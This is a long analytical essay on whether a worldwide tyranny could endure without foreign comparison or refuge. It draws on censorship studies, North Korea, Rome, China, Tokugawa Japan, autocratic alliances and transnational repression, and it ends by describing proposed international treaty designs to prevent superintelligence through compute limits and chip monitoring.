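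Comparing counties also misses anything that happened everywhere at once. On the evening of 9 November 1989, Günter Schabowski, a member of the Politburo, mistakenly announced that new travel rules took effect immediately. According to *Medialization in Opposing Systems* (2019), a West German news programme then reported that the gates of the Wall were "wide open". They were not, but East Berliners who heard the report went to the checkpoints and demanded to pass, and the guards gave way that night. Buhl, in *Window to the West*, also describes people flocking to the Wall after West German television interpreted the announcement for them. By then the protests had been growing for weeks and Honecker had resigned. Television hastened the opening of the Wall, but it is less clear that it caused the revolution.

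### Uncensored news in China

For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them 18 months of free access to software that bypassed the country's internet controls. Nearly half of those students never used it, and almost none of the rest spent any time on blocked foreign news sites.

Chen and Yang also sent some students newsletters about foreign news sites for four months and offered them $2.50 for each of four quiz answers they could find on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment ended. They became more pessimistic about the economy, more sceptical of the government and keener on institutional change. Across all the measures, the median student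 in this group moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

The students were no more likely to protest, but they were more likely to plan to leave for graduate school abroad, which suggests that comparison and exit work together. Under a worldwide tyranny, the same students would have no foreign university to apply to, and they would have to act on their discontent in some other way or not at all.

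Before the experiment, 69% of the students Chen and Yang asked directly said they did not trust the central government. The estimate was 70% in a different group, who could answer without revealing their individual views. So the students were not hiding much from the researchers, and distrust was already common on campuses where nobody was marching.

The students who read censored news also spread little of it to others. If one student in a dormitory room followed a censored story, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. In Chen and Yang's simulation, giving every student the software would leave censorship intact, but adding the encouragement would inform the whole student body. A regime has little need to block outside information if its subjects are not curious about it. The American Economic Association (2019) reported that Yang advises opponents of censorship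 to work on the demand for information as well as the supply.

Foreign news can also improve people's opinion of their own country. *Information from Abroad* (Huang and Yeh, 2017) reports a survey experiment with 1,200 Chinese internet users. People who admired the West and thought poorly of their government tended to choose articles that praised foreign countries or criticised China. Reading the fairly positive articles about foreign countries made the people who chose them think better of China. Huang and Yeh attribute this to a rosy picture of life abroad that circulates in China, which is more flattering than even friendly Western reports. Huang told Asia Society that censoring foreign media could therefore be counterproductive for the government.

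That result comes from one sitting with selected articles, whereas Chen and Yang followed their students for 18 months. The two studies are compatible if accurate news about foreign living standards makes China look good but accurate news about Chinese politics does not. Chinese readers seem to treat the two subjects differently, since Wang and Westwood found that they generally prefer articles that oppose the government's position on domestic affairs and articles that agree with its position on foreign affairs.

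Governments can also shape the comparison with freer countries instead of blocking it. *Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes?* analyses more than 800,000 posts by Chinese state-affiliated media and finds that these outlets regularly post bad news about rival countries. It argues that such posts frighten people away from democracy without necessarily making them like their own government more. A world regime would have no troubled free countries to point to, so it would have to rely on old stories about the chaos that came before it.

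### What officials saw abroad

These studies all concern ordinary people, mostly young ones, whereas Caplan's argument depends on a few hundred officials. The Soviet case fits his argument well. Gorbachev recalled in his memoirs that trips to Western Europe in the 1970s made him ask why Soviet citizens lived worse. On a visit to Canada in 1983 he talked at length with the Soviet ambassador, Alexander Yakovlev, who had studied at Columbia University and later became the Politburo's chief advocate of freer speech. Boris Yeltsin wrote of his despair after walking around a Texas supermarket in September 1989. A little over two years later, he banned the Communist Party in Russia.

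But those accounts come from reformers explaining themselves, and other officials who knew the West drew different conclusions. Vladimir Kryuchkov ran Soviet foreign intelligence for fourteen years, and in August 1991 he helped lead the coup against Gorbachev. Deng Xiaoping toured Japan and the United States in 1978 and 1979 and came home wanting to adopt their technology and some of their economics while keeping the Party in charge. Pol Pot became a communist as a student in Paris. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, and Bashar al-Assad trained as an eye doctor in London.

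On average, exposure to freer countries seems to have the effect Caplan describes. Stegmann cites a cross-country study by the economist Antonio Spilimbergo, who found that people educated abroad promote democracy at home, but only if they studied in democracies. This average effect may not be enough when a single ruler holds power and has chosen his heir from his own family.

A commenter on Econlib suggested that successors are softer because the first dictator gets rid of everyone nearly as ruthless as he is. Like Caplan's own point about opportunists, this explanation doesn't depend on there being foreign countries.

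Rulers also learn from other rulers' failures. After 1991, the Chinese Communist Party had scholars study the Soviet collapse at length to avoid the same mistakes. A world regime could learn only from its own failures.

### Does democracy spread between countries?

Portugal's dictatorship fell in April 1974, and Spain held free elections in 1977, less than two years after Franco died. Over the next thirteen years, most of South America's military governments gave way to elected ones. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *The Third Wave* (1991) that Spain's example mattered there because it undercut the belief that Catholic countries of Iberian culture were unsuited to democracy. Spain also showed how reformers inside a regime could negotiate the change with moderates in the opposition. But the example was available to rulers as well as their opponents. Augusto Pinochet, Chile's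 dictator, attended Franco's funeral in Madrid in 1975 and stayed in power until 1990. The debt crisis of 1982 and Argentina's defeat in the Falklands also pushed toward elected government, so the timing of the transitions alone cannot show how much Spain's example contributed.

Democracies cluster geographically. Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward (2006) found that since 1815 a country has had about a 75% chance of being a democracy if most of its neighbours were democracies, and about 14% if most were not. But neighbours often share their level of wealth, their religion and their foreign patron, any of which could explain the clustering. Daniel Brinks and Michael Coppedge (2006) looked at changes over time and found that countries tended to move towards the average of their neighbours, whether that meant more democracy or less.

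Christian Houle, Mark Kayser and Jun Xiang (2016) studied the fall of dictatorships separately from what replaces them. They found that democratic neighbours had little effect on whether a dictatorship fell, but made democracy more likely to follow one that had fallen for other reasons.

If this is right, losing all free examples would hardly protect any particular regime, but it would make autocracy itself last longer. A typical dictatorship has about a 5% chance of ending each year, but the chance of escaping autocracy is only about 2.5%, so an unbroken spell of autocracy lasts 40 years on average. Suppose that with no democracy left to copy, only one in ten collapses led to democracy. The yearly chance of escape would fall to 0.5% and the average spell would be 200 years, although the average regime would still last only 20. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the true share could be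 higher or lower.

Protest spreads across borders more readily than democracy does. Naked Capitalism's *Contagious Protests* (2020) reports that in countries where more than 30% of people use social media, 3.1 more protests per million people abroad lead to 1.2 more per million at home. The best-known case began in Tunisia, where protests rose from none in November 2010 to almost 15 per million people in January 2011. Crowds in Egypt, Libya, Yemen and Syria followed within weeks, copying people who had been living under a dictator a month earlier.

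Four Arab rulers fell in the first wave of the Arab Spring, but only Tunisia became a democracy, and it remained one for about ten years. Dimitrov notes that scholars have found that regimes with rigid political structures were more likely to collapse than monarchies, which had more room to adapt. His own explanation of which communist governments survived 1989 is similar.

### North Korea

North Korea has an obvious comparison in South Korea, whose people speak the same language and shared the same history until 1945. South Korea's central bank estimates that average income there is nearly thirty times that in the North. The Kim family has nevertheless ruled North Korea since 1948.

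The North Korean government protects itself mainly by keeping its people from comparing their lives with those in freer countries. Ordinary North Koreans have no access to the global internet, and officials alter radios to receive only state stations. In December 2020 the government adopted a law against "reactionary ideology and culture". It punishes people who watch South Korean films and dramas with years of forced labour, and it allows the death penalty for those who distribute them on a large scale. A 2023 law punishes people for speaking in a South Korean style.

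In September 2025 the UN human rights office published a review of North Korea since 2014, drawing on interviews with more than 300 people who had left. The office concluded that no other population in the world lives under such restrictions. It found that surveillance had become more pervasive, partly through new technology, and that the authorities had used the death penalty more, including for sharing foreign television series.

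Foreign media still reaches North Koreans. In a large South Korean government survey, more than four-fifths of the refugees who had left between 2016 and 2020 reported watching foreign videos before they went. Refugees are not typical, since a taste for foreign dramas may be one reason they left, but the government would not threaten people with death for watching if nobody did it. Many North Koreans therefore know roughly how people in the South live and still don't revolt, so ignorance is only part of the explanation. In terms of the strike example, the penalties have raised everyone's threshold so far that knowing more hardly matters.

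North Korea's rulers evidently believe that comparison with freer countries is dangerous. They know their country better than outsiders do, but they could still be wrong. East Germany's leaders believed the same about Western television for twenty years and tore down aerials because of it, then concluded that they had been wrong.

### Where comparison could come from without a free country

If every free country disappeared, people could still compare their lives with what they remembered from before. The Baltic states were independent until the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940. On 23 August 1989, the fiftieth anniversary of the pact between Hitler and Stalin that led to the annexation, up to two million people joined hands in a line across all three countries. Many of the older people in that line remembered independence. After a century of tyranny, no such witnesses would be left, and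 even living ones may not help much. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the hero asks an old man in a pub whether life was better before the Party, but the man recalls only disconnected details, such as top hats and beer measures.

Written history can preserve examples of freer government after those governments are gone. The founders of the United States had no large republic to copy in 1787, so they argued from Greece and Rome. Hamilton, Madison and Jay signed the Federalist Papers "Publius", after a founder of the Roman republic. But the founders also had more than a century of experience with elected colonial assemblies, and it is hard to know how much the books would have helped without it. Gibbon describes Romans who had read the same history and stayed under their emperors.

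Religion and fiction can give people a standard for judging their rulers that no country has ever met. In the English rising of 1381, the preacher John Ball asked who had been a gentleman when Adam dug and Eve spun. His listeners could see the point without knowing of a freer kingdom, although the rising failed within weeks. Copies of Orwell's Nineteen Eighty-Four circulated illegally in Eastern Europe, and the Polish poet Czesław Miłosz reported that Party members were amazed at how well a man who had never lived in Russia understood their lives. Readers of such a forbidden book learn that somebody else has noticed what they have, which begins to undo preference falsification, the hiding of one's real views in public.

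A regime's own promises are harder to suppress than a novel. On 5 December 1965 a small group of dissidents gathered in Moscow's Pushkin Square with a banner asking the government to respect the Soviet constitution. The police broke up the gathering within minutes, so the constitution gave the protesters an argument but did not protect them. Any world tyranny that had grown out of a lawful institution would also have a founding charter full of promises that dissidents could quote.

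The most practical substitute for comparison with a freer country is comparison between places under the same rulers. In late 1978 eighteen farming families in Xiaogang, a village in the Chinese province of Anhui, secretly agreed to divide up the collective's land and keep whatever they grew above the state's quota. Their harvest rose sharply the next year. Chinese state media have polished the story since, but the general pattern is well documented. Farmers in neighbouring villages saw that the arrangement worked better and copied it, sympathetic provincial leaders protected it, and Deng's government extended it to the whole country.

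Rulers who wanted to prevent comparisons between provinces would have to make every province equally badly off, or stop people in one from hearing about the others. Both take a lot of resources, and local officials who quietly bend the rules to meet their targets would keep recreating the differences. However, comparing provinces shows people only that some policies are better than others. Chinese farmers got their land back through such comparisons, but they did not get a vote. To get one, people would still need to have read about, remembered or imagined a government they could remove.

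## Empires without rivals, and governments that police for one another

No regime has ruled the whole world, so nobody has seen how long one would last. A few empires came close by ruling most of the world their subjects knew, with no neighbour of equal strength. Groups of governments have also come close by putting down one another's revolts and returning one another's fugitives.

In each of the three empires usually given as examples, the rulers, the regime and the system lasted for very different lengths of time.

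| Empire | Rulers | Regime | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Average reign of 7 years before 284 and 11 years from then to 395 | Dynasties, in the west rarely longer than a century | Rule by emperors: about 500 years in the west, nearly 1,500 in the east |
| China | Just over half died naturally in office | Dynasties, averaging 70 years | Rule by emperors, 221 BC to 1912 |
| Tokugawa Japan | 15 shoguns, averaging about 18 years | One family, 1603 to 1868 | Rule by shoguns, with gaps, from the 1190s to 1868 |

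### Rome

Gibbon's emperors could reach their enemies almost anywhere, but they were not safe themselves. The engineer Joseph Saleh (2019) listed 69 rulers of the unified empire, from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395, and 43 of them died by homicide, by suicide or in battle. Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, reused his list and found that the danger was greatest just after an emperor took the throne, fell for about thirteen years and then rose sharply. Before 284 an emperor lasted about as long as the average dictator has since the Second World War. Men who inherited the throne lasted longer than men who seized it, though inheritance was also easier in quiet times.

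Later emperors had stronger neighbours but died violently less often. About 43% of all 175 emperors down to the fall of Constantinople in 1453 died violently, which implies a rate of 31% for the 106 emperors missing from Saleh's list. Most of those 106 had Persians, Arabs or Turks within reach of their capital. Part of the drop arises because Byzantine usurpers often blinded a rival or shut him in a monastery instead of killing him. Still, there is no evidence in these figures that having no equal abroad made an emperor safer.

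Rule by emperors was much more secure in Rome than any individual emperor. After officers of the imperial guard killed Caligula in AD 41, senators discussed restoring the republic. The rest of the guard proclaimed his uncle Claudius emperor, and the senators soon gave way. They knew of another form of government and had a rare chance to bring it back, but the soldiers wanted an emperor.

Outsiders did much to end the western Roman Empire. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, attribute its decline to the loss of its military lead over Persia and the Germanic confederacies, which threatened its long frontier from several directions. Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome*, thinks its collapse was overdue, since every empire that did not become a nation state has eventually broken up. He finds it more surprising that no similar empire ever arose in Europe again. Rome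 had ruled more than 80% of Europe's people, and no later power ruled more than about 20%.

Scheidel also argues that Rome's long peace came with stagnation in science and technology. This stagnation became dangerous when Rome's rivals eventually caught up, a risk that Caplan thinks a world totalitarian state would escape.

### Imperial China

China had no equal in its region for most of two thousand years, and its emperors lost power in much the same way as modern dictators. In *What Can the Chinese Communist Party Learn from Chinese Emperors?*, the political scientist Yuhua Wang traced how 282 emperors left office. Of these, 152 died naturally. Elites murdered, deposed or forced out 76, civil wars removed 32, and foreign wars removed seven. Those seven are about 5% of the 130 who did not die naturally, almost exactly the share of modern dictators in Svolik's count who fell to foreign intervention.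 Rulers had most to fear from the people around them, whether or not they faced rival states.

Having a named heir protected emperors better than isolation did. Wang found that emperors who had named one were 64% less likely to lose the throne by force, though those who were already secure may have found it easier to name an heir. In Caplan's view, succession was the weak point of the Soviet and Chinese regimes. A world dictatorship that passed from parent to child might handle succession better, as North Korea's has so far.

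Wang also finds that members of the old elite, not nomads or peasants, overthrew most dynasties. The dynasties lasted 70 years on average, which implies a yearly chance of falling of about 1.4%, the same as for the communist regimes. Laid end to end, his 49 dynasties would fill 3,430 years, but the imperial period lasted only about 2,130, so many of them must have ruled parts of China at the same time. Ko and colleagues report that a single authority held the country for 1,008 of the 1,800 years after AD 0. People therefore rebuilt the Chinese empire repeatedly, and during the gaps a subject might have had another Chinese state to flee to.

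Ko and colleagues argue that the direction of attack explains why China kept reuniting and Europe didn't. In their model, an army weakens with distance from its capital, and its cost rises with the square of its strength. Suppose a threatened frontier needs an army of strength 1, and an army based in the middle of the country loses half its strength on the way to either end. If enemies threaten both ends, an empire needs an army of strength 2 in the middle, which costs 4. Two states with capitals at their own frontiers each need an army of strength 1, at a total cost of 2. If enemies threaten only one end, an empire can put its capital there and pay 1 out of the whole country's taxes, while in a divided country the frontier state must pay the same from half the taxes.

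China's major invasions before 1800 all came from the northern steppe, while Europe's came from several sides. Ko and colleagues used Chinese records covering 2,060 years to test whether the steppe threat helped keep China united. In the long run, each extra nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher chance that China was united. Attacks averaged 2.5 a decade, and China was united in 59% of decades. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that without attacks it would have been united in only about 40%. That is a long extrapolation from a correlation, and the droughts that drove nomads south may also have affected Chinese unity in other ways.

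If the finding holds, an outside enemy helped to keep the empire together, and a world government would not have one. In the model, however, a world state would be cheap to run, because an empire with no enemies needs no army, while rival states waste money on arms against one another. But the model takes the number of states as given and leaves out the risk of provinces breaking away, which Caplan thought would be the main danger to rulers in a totalitarian world.

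When a united China did fall apart, huge numbers of people died. Ko and colleagues count five Chinese wars before 1750 that each killed more than five million people, compared with two in Europe, though all such figures are rough. A worldwide regime might likewise last no longer than others and still be far more dangerous when it broke up.

The strongest evidence that outside comparison matters is what followed each dynasty's collapse. For more than two thousand years, rebels who overthrew a dynasty founded another one, or tried to. In 1911 army officers and provincial leaders overthrew the Qing dynasty and set up a republic. By then thousands of Chinese students had been to Japan, and Sun Yat-sen, the revolution's best-known leader, had gone to school in Hawaii. As with the modern dictatorships that Houle, Kayser and Xiang studied, foreign examples seem to have mattered most for what replaced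 the old regime. The evidence is far from decisive, because foreign armies had been beating the Qing since 1839, and the republic soon gave way to warlords. The imperial system ended once in about 2,130 years, a hazard of roughly 0.05% a year. That is below the 0.07% that would give a system an even chance of lasting a thousand years, though no single dynasty lasted nearly that long.

### Tokugawa Japan

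Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed in the emperor's name, is the best case for the claim that closing a country makes its regime last. In the 1630s the government banned Japanese people from leaving, on pain of death, and expelled the Portuguese. From 1641 it confined Dutch traders to a small artificial island at Nagasaki. Limited trade with China, Korea and the Ryukyu islands continued. The regime then lasted more than two centuries without a foreign war or a serious challenge from a rival lord.

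In July 1853 four American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry entered Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun's government signed a treaty the next year. Within fifteen years of Perry's arrival, an alliance led by the south-western domains of Satsuma and Chōshū had overthrown the shogunate. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, argue that the old arrangement became untenable because Japan could meet the new threat only by pooling its resources under a central government. The much larger Qing empire had to defend a long coast and a land frontier at once, and it wavered between central and provincial control until it collapsed.

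Exit and comparison also played a part once Japan was no longer sealed. In 1863 the lords of Chōshū smuggled five young samurai to Britain despite the travel ban. One of them, Itō Hirobumi, became Japan's first prime minister. Foreign pressure ended the shogunate, but autocratic rule continued. The men who took power in 1868 abolished the domains and built a modern state, which they ruled as an oligarchy.

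Japan's long peace had causes besides closed borders. The shoguns made the lords live in Edo in alternate years and keep their families there permanently, so any lord who rebelled put his wife and heir at risk. Peasants could not leave the country, but it had well over two hundred domains, and they sometimes fled in groups to the next lord's land to protest against taxes. By the 1830s famine, debt and unrest were straining the government, and it might have fallen eventually even without Perry's arrival. No one can say when, because there is no similar regime that stayed closed to compare it with.

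### Why these empires are a poor guide to a world government

Rome, China and Japan are famous because they lasted. A list of empires chosen by size would also include some that fell or split without a foreign rival bringing them down. The Qin dynasty, which first united China, was the most intrusive of its early governments. It burned books, conscripted huge numbers of labourers and punished harshly. Rebels from inside the empire overthrew it about fourteen years after unification, and within four years of its founder's death. Chinggis Khan's Mongol empire, the largest land empire in history, split apart in 1260, when two of his grandsons fought over the succession.

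All these governments also lacked the means to control most of their subjects closely. Sng and Moriguchi (2014), in *Asia's little divergence*, argue that the larger a ruler's domain, the less closely he could watch his officials, who used that freedom to extort money from taxpayers. To prevent this, he had to keep taxes low and government small. Modern communications remove much of that limit. A world government could hear from any province within seconds and move troops there in a day, and in Ko and colleagues' model, a state that projects force easily over long distances can hold a large territory more cheaply. A world government could therefore be more intrusive and harder to break up than any past empire.

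Wang's later research, described in the Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power*, found that emperors with the longest reigns ruled weak states, while those with the shortest reigns ruled strong ones. An elite united enough to build a strong state is also united enough to remove its ruler. It is uncertain whether modern surveillance has ended this trade-off between a strong state and a secure ruler, since the people who run the surveillance belong to the elite.

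*Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, an unsigned website, reproduces a comparison by Chen and Lin (2026) in which killings of rulers fell in parallel in China and Europe after about 700 and were close to zero in both by 1800. If that is right, rulers became safer at about the same pace in divided Europe as in mostly united China, and the number of rival states does not explain the decline. But the website is a second-hand source, and the figures cover only killings.

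### Governments that put down one another's revolts

In his Volokh Conspiracy post, Somin warned that a world government might organise a cartel among nation-states. Governments have also formed cartels without a world government. In November 1820, after revolutions in Spain, Portugal and Naples, the rulers of Austria, Prussia and Russia met at Troppau in Silesia. They signed a protocol under which a state would lose its place in the European alliance if it changed its government by a revolution that threatened other states. The signatories would bring it back by force if necessary.

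They acted on this. An Austrian army restored the king of Naples to absolute power in March 1821 and helped crush a rising in Piedmont the next month. In 1823 France, with the approval of the three eastern powers, sent a large army into Spain and restored Ferdinand VII's absolute rule. In those countries, outside powers now kept tyranny in place.

Britain refused to sign. Its foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, accepted that Austria had a special interest in Naples but rejected any general right to suppress revolutions. British sea power also kept the alliance from helping Spain recover its American colonies. The arrangement weakened in 1830, when France had a revolution and nobody invaded. In 1848 risings across Europe drove its chief architect, the Austrian chancellor Metternich, into exile in London, where many of the people he had pursued also found refuge.

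London sheltered the Italian revolutionary Giuseppe Mazzini and, after 1849, Karl Marx, whom France, Belgium and Prussia had each expelled. In 1858 an Italian exile, Felice Orsini, tried to kill the French emperor Napoleon III with bombs made in England. France protested, and the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, proposed a tougher law against conspiracies to murder abroad. Parliament defeated him, and he resigned. Such a refuge lasts only while its voters and politicians tolerate the trouble it causes.

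South America's military governments tried something similar in the 1970s. Under Operation Condor, which Chile, Argentina, Uruguay, Paraguay and Bolivia set up in November 1975 and Brazil later joined, their security services exchanged files, seized one another's exiles and murdered some of them. Argentina had been a refuge for Chileans and Uruguayans until its own army took power in March 1976. Two months later, two exiled Uruguayan politicians, Zelmar Michelini and Héctor Gutiérrez Ruiz, were murdered in Buenos Aires. Other exiles escaped to Mexico, Sweden and France and publicised what was happening. All six dictatorships had ended by 1990, so closing the region to exiles did not keep any of them in power for long.

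Today's equivalents are usually regional organisations. Saudi and Emirati forces entered Bahrain in March 2011 as part of a Gulf Cooperation Council operation, while Bahrain's government crushed mass protests. In January 2022 a Russian-led alliance sent troops to Kazakhstan during deadly unrest and withdrew them within two weeks. In *Clubs of Autocrats* (2022), the political scientist Maria Debre found that autocracies were more likely to survive if they belonged to regional organisations with mostly autocratic members. Christina Cottiero and Stephan Haggard (2023) found that membership of such organisations was associated with less political liberalisation.

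These results would be expected if autocrats help one another, but they could also arise because autocracies that already have secure, like-minded neighbours are more likely to join. All the evidence comes from a world in which many democracies remained outside, so it cannot show what a cartel of all governments would achieve.

### Pursuing exiles abroad

Governments now cooperate against exiles often enough for researchers to count the cases. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, keeps a database of transnational repression, meaning attempts by governments to silence critics in other countries. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) records 126 new incidents in 2025, bringing the total since 2014 to 1,375. At least 54 governments have used such methods, and Freedom House has logged incidents in 107 host countries.

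Detentions (49) and unlawful deportations (48) made up more than three-quarters of these incidents in 2025, while assassinations were few. The first two usually need help from the authorities in the country where the exile lives. More than half the incidents took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa, where governments worked together. Kenya's foreign minister admitted in May 2025 that Kenyan police had helped Ugandan agents seize Kizza Besigye, a Ugandan opposition leader, in Nairobi in November 2024. He is now on trial for treason in Uganda.

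The true scale is probably larger, because the database includes only direct, physical incidents and leaves out telephone threats, spying on exiles' computers and pressure on relatives at home. The Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* cites an American intelligence assessment that at least 74 countries bought commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023, though not all of them used it against exiles. Even so, the incidents are few compared with the millions of people who have fled repression and live abroad. Governments target prominent critics and rely on those cases to intimidate other exiles.

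Interpol, which national police forces use to share information, gives governments an easier way to pursue people abroad. A member can request a Red Notice, which asks police everywhere to find a wanted person. Interpol's constitution forbids political cases, but under its rules it presumes that a member's request is reasonable. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan report that a task force of 45 people reviews more than 10,000 Red Notices a year, or about one per reviewer every working day. According to leaked documents, Interpol approved 90% of Russia's requests even after it introduced extra checks in 2022. When the targets complained, they won about half the time. People with strong cases are the most likely to complain, so this does not mean that half of Russia's notices were political.

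An Interpol Red Notice works only if the host government acts on it. In May 2025, at El Salvador's request, Interpol issued Red Notices for Ivania Cruz and Rudy Joya, two human rights lawyers living in Spain. Interpol later withdrew the notices as politically motivated. Cruz and Joya still faced extradition proceedings, but they received asylum in 2026.

A government can close an exit without intending to cooperate with the regime people are fleeing. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan find that democracies rarely if ever help foreign security services directly, but sometimes do the same harm through their immigration systems. In 2025 the United States deported two Russians, a dissident and an army deserter, and Russia arrested both on arrival. The United States also sent dozens of asylum-seekers back to Iran, including people who had taken part in the protests there.

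### Helsinki

Cooperation between governments can also open a closed country to scrutiny. On 1 August 1975 thirty-five states, including the Soviet Union, the United States and nearly every country in Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act. Soviet leaders wanted it chiefly because it treated Europe's post-war borders as inviolable. In return they promised to respect human rights and make it easier for families to reunite and information to cross borders. The Act was not legally binding, but Soviet newspapers printed the full text.

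Soviet dissidents tried to hold their government to the promises it had made in the Helsinki Final Act. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected evidence of violations and passed it to Western embassies and journalists. Western radio stations broadcast the findings into the Soviet Union. Czech dissidents cited the Act in Charter 77, and East Germans quoted it in applications to emigrate. Follow-up conferences in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna gave Western governments regular occasions to raise individual cases.

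The Soviet authorities responded with arrests. A court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile, and in September 1982 the last members still free disbanded the Moscow group. In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas argued that the Act nevertheless helped bring down communist rule by giving opponents a shared standard and Western governments a reason to press their cases. That is plausible, but the pressure produced few concessions until Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West. It gave his reforms a direction but probably did not cause them.

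The Troppau and Helsinki agreements both reassured governments about the existing order. But some of the Helsinki signatories were rivals with an interest in exposing one another's abuses, and some had newspapers that their governments did not control. The Soviet constitution already promised freedom of speech, but foreign governments had not signed it, as they had the Helsinki agreement.

### One government that refuses

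The number of states matters less than whether at least one will accept exiles, allow free publication and refuse to cooperate with a tyrant. The three states in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* offered no refuge. Europe had dozens of states in the 1850s, and Britain was often the main refuge for revolutionaries whom most of the others expelled.

Having more governments protects fugitives better if each government decides independently. Suppose each has only a one-in-twenty chance of refusing a tyrant's demand for a fugitive. The chance that at least one refuses is 14% with three governments and more than 99.9% with 190. But if a single power can threaten or pay all of them, their decisions are no longer independent, and 190 governments may offer little more protection than three.

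People who flee also have to be able to reach a government willing to take them. In February 2025 Thailand deported forty Uyghur men to China after holding them for more than a decade. Other countries had offered to take them in, and the UN refugee agency had asked to see them. A Thai minister said the deportation had spared his country retaliation from China.

Exit and outside comparison can depend on more than one foreign state. In 1989 East Germans relied on West Germany for citizenship and uncensored news, but Hungary's government let them out. It was still communist and had to suspend a 1969 agreement with East Germany to do so.

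## What a global body to prevent advanced AI would control

Hungary could let East Germans out in 1989 because its government still controlled its own border. Whether a government could do the same under a worldwide ban on advanced AI depends on the powers of the organisation enforcing the ban, here called an AI-prevention body. Advocates of such a body mostly want to stop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. No such body exists, so we can only judge its powers from proposals, which differ most in whom the body would watch and what it would do to a government that refused to comply.

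The proposals fall into three designs.

| Design | Who belongs | What the body watches | Whom it can punish | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: treaty among sovereign states | States that sign | Large clusters of AI chips, chip factories and a small number of researchers | Member states, which punish their own citizens | Members stop selling it AI chips |
| B: coalition that also compels outsiders | A group strong enough to put pressure on everyone else | The same, plus secret projects in states outside the coalition | States, whether or not they have joined | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes |
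| C: world government | Everyone | What each person does | Individuals, directly | No state has the power to refuse |

No detailed plan is purely Design A, because its advocates all want some way to stop a country that stays outside.

### Design A: a treaty that watches chips

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted its fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want nearly every country to join, but an Executive Council would hold the power, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree before the council took any new step, and together they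 could amend the treaty without the consent of the other members, who could only suggest changes.

The United States and China must also both agree to any surprise inspection. If American spies suspected a secret data centre in China, inspectors could visit it only if China consented. The two powers would therefore depend largely on their own intelligence agencies to catch each other's violations, while the council could inspect other members much more easily.

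Scher and colleagues propose limiting the computing used in training, the process that gives an AI model its abilities. This computing is measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Members would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. People could keep using existing models.

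To enforce these limits, members would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) and keep it in a declared building that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspections, cameras and electricity measurements would show whether a cluster was training a new model or only running an old one. Officials would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

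The research rules reach further into people's lives. Members would have to restrict work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, that spreads training over many small sites, or that improves AI chips. Where the treaty's technical staff prohibited such work outright, members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The staff could redraw the boundary unless the United States or China vetoed the change, so nobody can say how wide the ban would be in twenty years. The ban has a precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. The draft treaty gives nobody power to censor news or political opinion.

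Each government would police its own people, since the draft creates no international police force, court or army. But American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in any member country, though the researcher's own government could supervise. They could also monitor whether those researchers had changed jobs and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Even the larger figure is less than one person in 100,000 worldwide. If the rules ever covered everyone with a basic technical knowledge of AI, they would apply to millions of people, perhaps tens of millions.

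The draft treaty would make it easier for a few people to leave their countries. Members would have to offer asylum and safe travel documents to anyone who reports a violation in good faith, and to that person's family. A similar Cold War law, passed in 1949, let the United States admit up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families. But the treaty could also give governments a motive to keep other researchers at home, because a specialist who moved to a non-member country would be hard to monitor.

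### Design B: compelling states that refuse

The MIRI draft switches to Design B for governments that stay outside or cheat. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says members need not enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but must help, or at least not obstruct, others who take reasonable measures to do so. Those measures begin with trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans. Visa bans would fall partly on ordinary people, who would lose one way out of their country because of their government's actions.

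If these measures failed, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. It would need credible evidence but not prior permission, since the council would review the action afterwards. A member could leave the treaty on twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and could still be attacked if it then pursued superintelligence.

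The draft forbids members from using this force to take territory or change a regime. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for limited force. Eight months later the United States and Israel killed Iran's Supreme Leader. No treaty like this one bound them, but the sequence shows that a limited strike on a weapons programme can be followed by an attack on the government.

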